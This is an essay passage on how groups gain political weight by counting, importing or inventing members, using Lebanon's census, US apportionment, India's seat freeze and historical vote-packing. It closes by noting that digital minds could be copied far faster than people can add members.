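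Lebanon's last official census, held in 1932 under French rule, found slightly more Christians than Muslims. When the country became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed informally that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslim or Druze members.

*The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* (1999), by the political scientist Rania Maktabi, argues that even in the original count, officials strengthened the Christian position by choosing whom to include. They counted many emigrants, most of whom were Christian, and left some residents of Lebanon without citizenship.

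Muslims later outnumbered Christians, mainly because they had more children and fewer of them emigrated. Muslim politicians called for a new census and Christian politicians resisted. Without one, nobody could officially show how far each community's share of seats differed from its share of the population. The communities also disagreed about who should get citizenship. Lebanon has refused it to most Palestinian refugees, who are largely Sunni. A Maronite organization went to court to challenge a 1994 decree that naturalized more than 150,000 people, most of them Muslims.

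The ratio of six to five lasted until 1989. By then Lebanon had been in a civil war for 14 years, and the surviving members of a parliament elected in 1972 met in the Saudi city of Taif to negotiate an end to it. They agreed to divide the seats equally between Christians and Muslims, which raised the Muslim share from 45% to 50%, and to move much of the president's power to the cabinet. Christians are now about a third of the population by most estimates, so each Christian has about twice as much representation as each Muslim.

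The frozen ratio was one of the main grievances behind the war, but there were other causes. Palestinian armed groups were fighting Israel from Lebanese territory, Syria and Israel both intervened, and many Lebanese were angry about poverty. Lebanon had no accepted procedure for revising the ratio, whereas India's politicians had a vote they could lose in April and win in December.

### Members added and members invented

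None of these groups is known to have created new people to gain political weight. The aid company and the Missourians moved people who already existed, though the Missourians did so only for a day. Queen Anne's twelve peers were already adults when she gave them votes. In Oxford, somebody just wrote down names. Lebanon's officials changed the balance by choosing which people to count, and its politicians have preserved that balance by not holding another census.

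American states behave in much the same way today. Every ten years, the United States takes a census and divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. California set aside about $187 million to persuade its residents to fill in the 2020 census. New York lost a seat after that census and would have kept it if 89 more residents had been counted. For a state in that position, finding 89 uncounted residents is far easier than waiting for 89 births.

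There is fairly good historical evidence that groups will recruit, import or invent members when a rule rewards it, but much less evidence about whether they would create new ones.

### Do births respond to political weight?

India is the most useful of the four cases because the reward for population growth changed. Until the 1970s, a state could gain seats by growing faster than the others, but for the next fifty years it couldn't. If the prospect of more seats had driven births, the states' growth rates should have moved closer together once the seats were frozen. Instead, the ratio of northern to southern population rose only from 1.58 to 1.64 between 1951 and 1971, and much faster afterwards. Birth rates fell earlier in the south for other reasons, such as better schooling for girls and lower child mortality, which could have hidden a small political effect but not a large one.

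Leaders sometimes ask for more births. Mohan reports that N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, urged young couples to have more children and was willing to change state laws to encourage it. But he was also worried about his state's falling birth rate itself, and his appeal is not evidence that anyone had more children because of it.

In *The political economy of fertility* (2013), the economist Thorsten Janus compared countries and found higher birth rates in ethnically diverse countries with weak institutions. He expected this pattern if groups try to outnumber each other when nothing else protects them. But such countries differ from others in many ways that also affect births, so the comparison can't show that political rivalry was the cause.

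In *Protracted National Conflict and Fertility Change* (2000), the demographer Philippe Fargues studied Israelis and Palestinians, whose birth rates were high for their levels of education, and thought the conflict was part of the reason. Some of its effect was probably indirect, through welfare payments and foreign aid that made children less expensive to raise. This is perhaps the strongest case for births as a political weapon, but even here nobody can separate the effect of wanting a larger population from the effect of the financial support.

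The effect is likely to be small. In 2011 India had one Lok Sabha seat for every 2.2 million people, so under a population rule one more baby would have brought its state less than a two-millionth of a seat. The parents would have had to raise the child but would have shared that benefit with everyone in the state. Few couples would have a child for that, even if they cared deeply about politics. A government can strengthen the incentive by paying people to have children, but then it also has to pay for many children who would have been born anyway.

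### The cases that don't become famous

Open membership leads to packing less often than dramatic cases like Kansas, where people died, suggest. British ministers could have packed the House of Lords with new peers at any time in the last three centuries, but the creation of 1711–12 is the only one of its kind. Governments probably held back because they expected to be in opposition one day, with the other side's new peers sitting for life. The United States has divided House seats by population since the 1790s, except after the 1920 census, when Congress couldn't agree on a new division and kept the old one for the rest of the decade. States have often argued about the count, but there has been no obvious race to have children.

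There is also a bias in the other direction. The Missourians were easy to catch because thousands of them came and Leavenworth reported more votes than it had people. A group that added 5% more voters, with plausible names and addresses, might never have appeared in a history book. Four cases can't show how often either thing happens.

### Cost and speed

Digital minds would differ most from these newcomers in how quickly and cheaply someone could add them. A child takes 18 years to become a voter, and the aid company took most of a year to move about 1,250 people. Missourians could reach a Kansas polling place in a few days, and Queen Anne made her peers in about the same time. Both of those quick additions decided votes, but nobody has shown that births ever did. If copying a mind takes hours and very little money, creating a real member could be almost as easy as writing a false name on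 Oxford's list. Because raising children is slow and expensive, human institutions have had decades to argue about dates and quotas, but a digital faction might need only a weekend to add its members.
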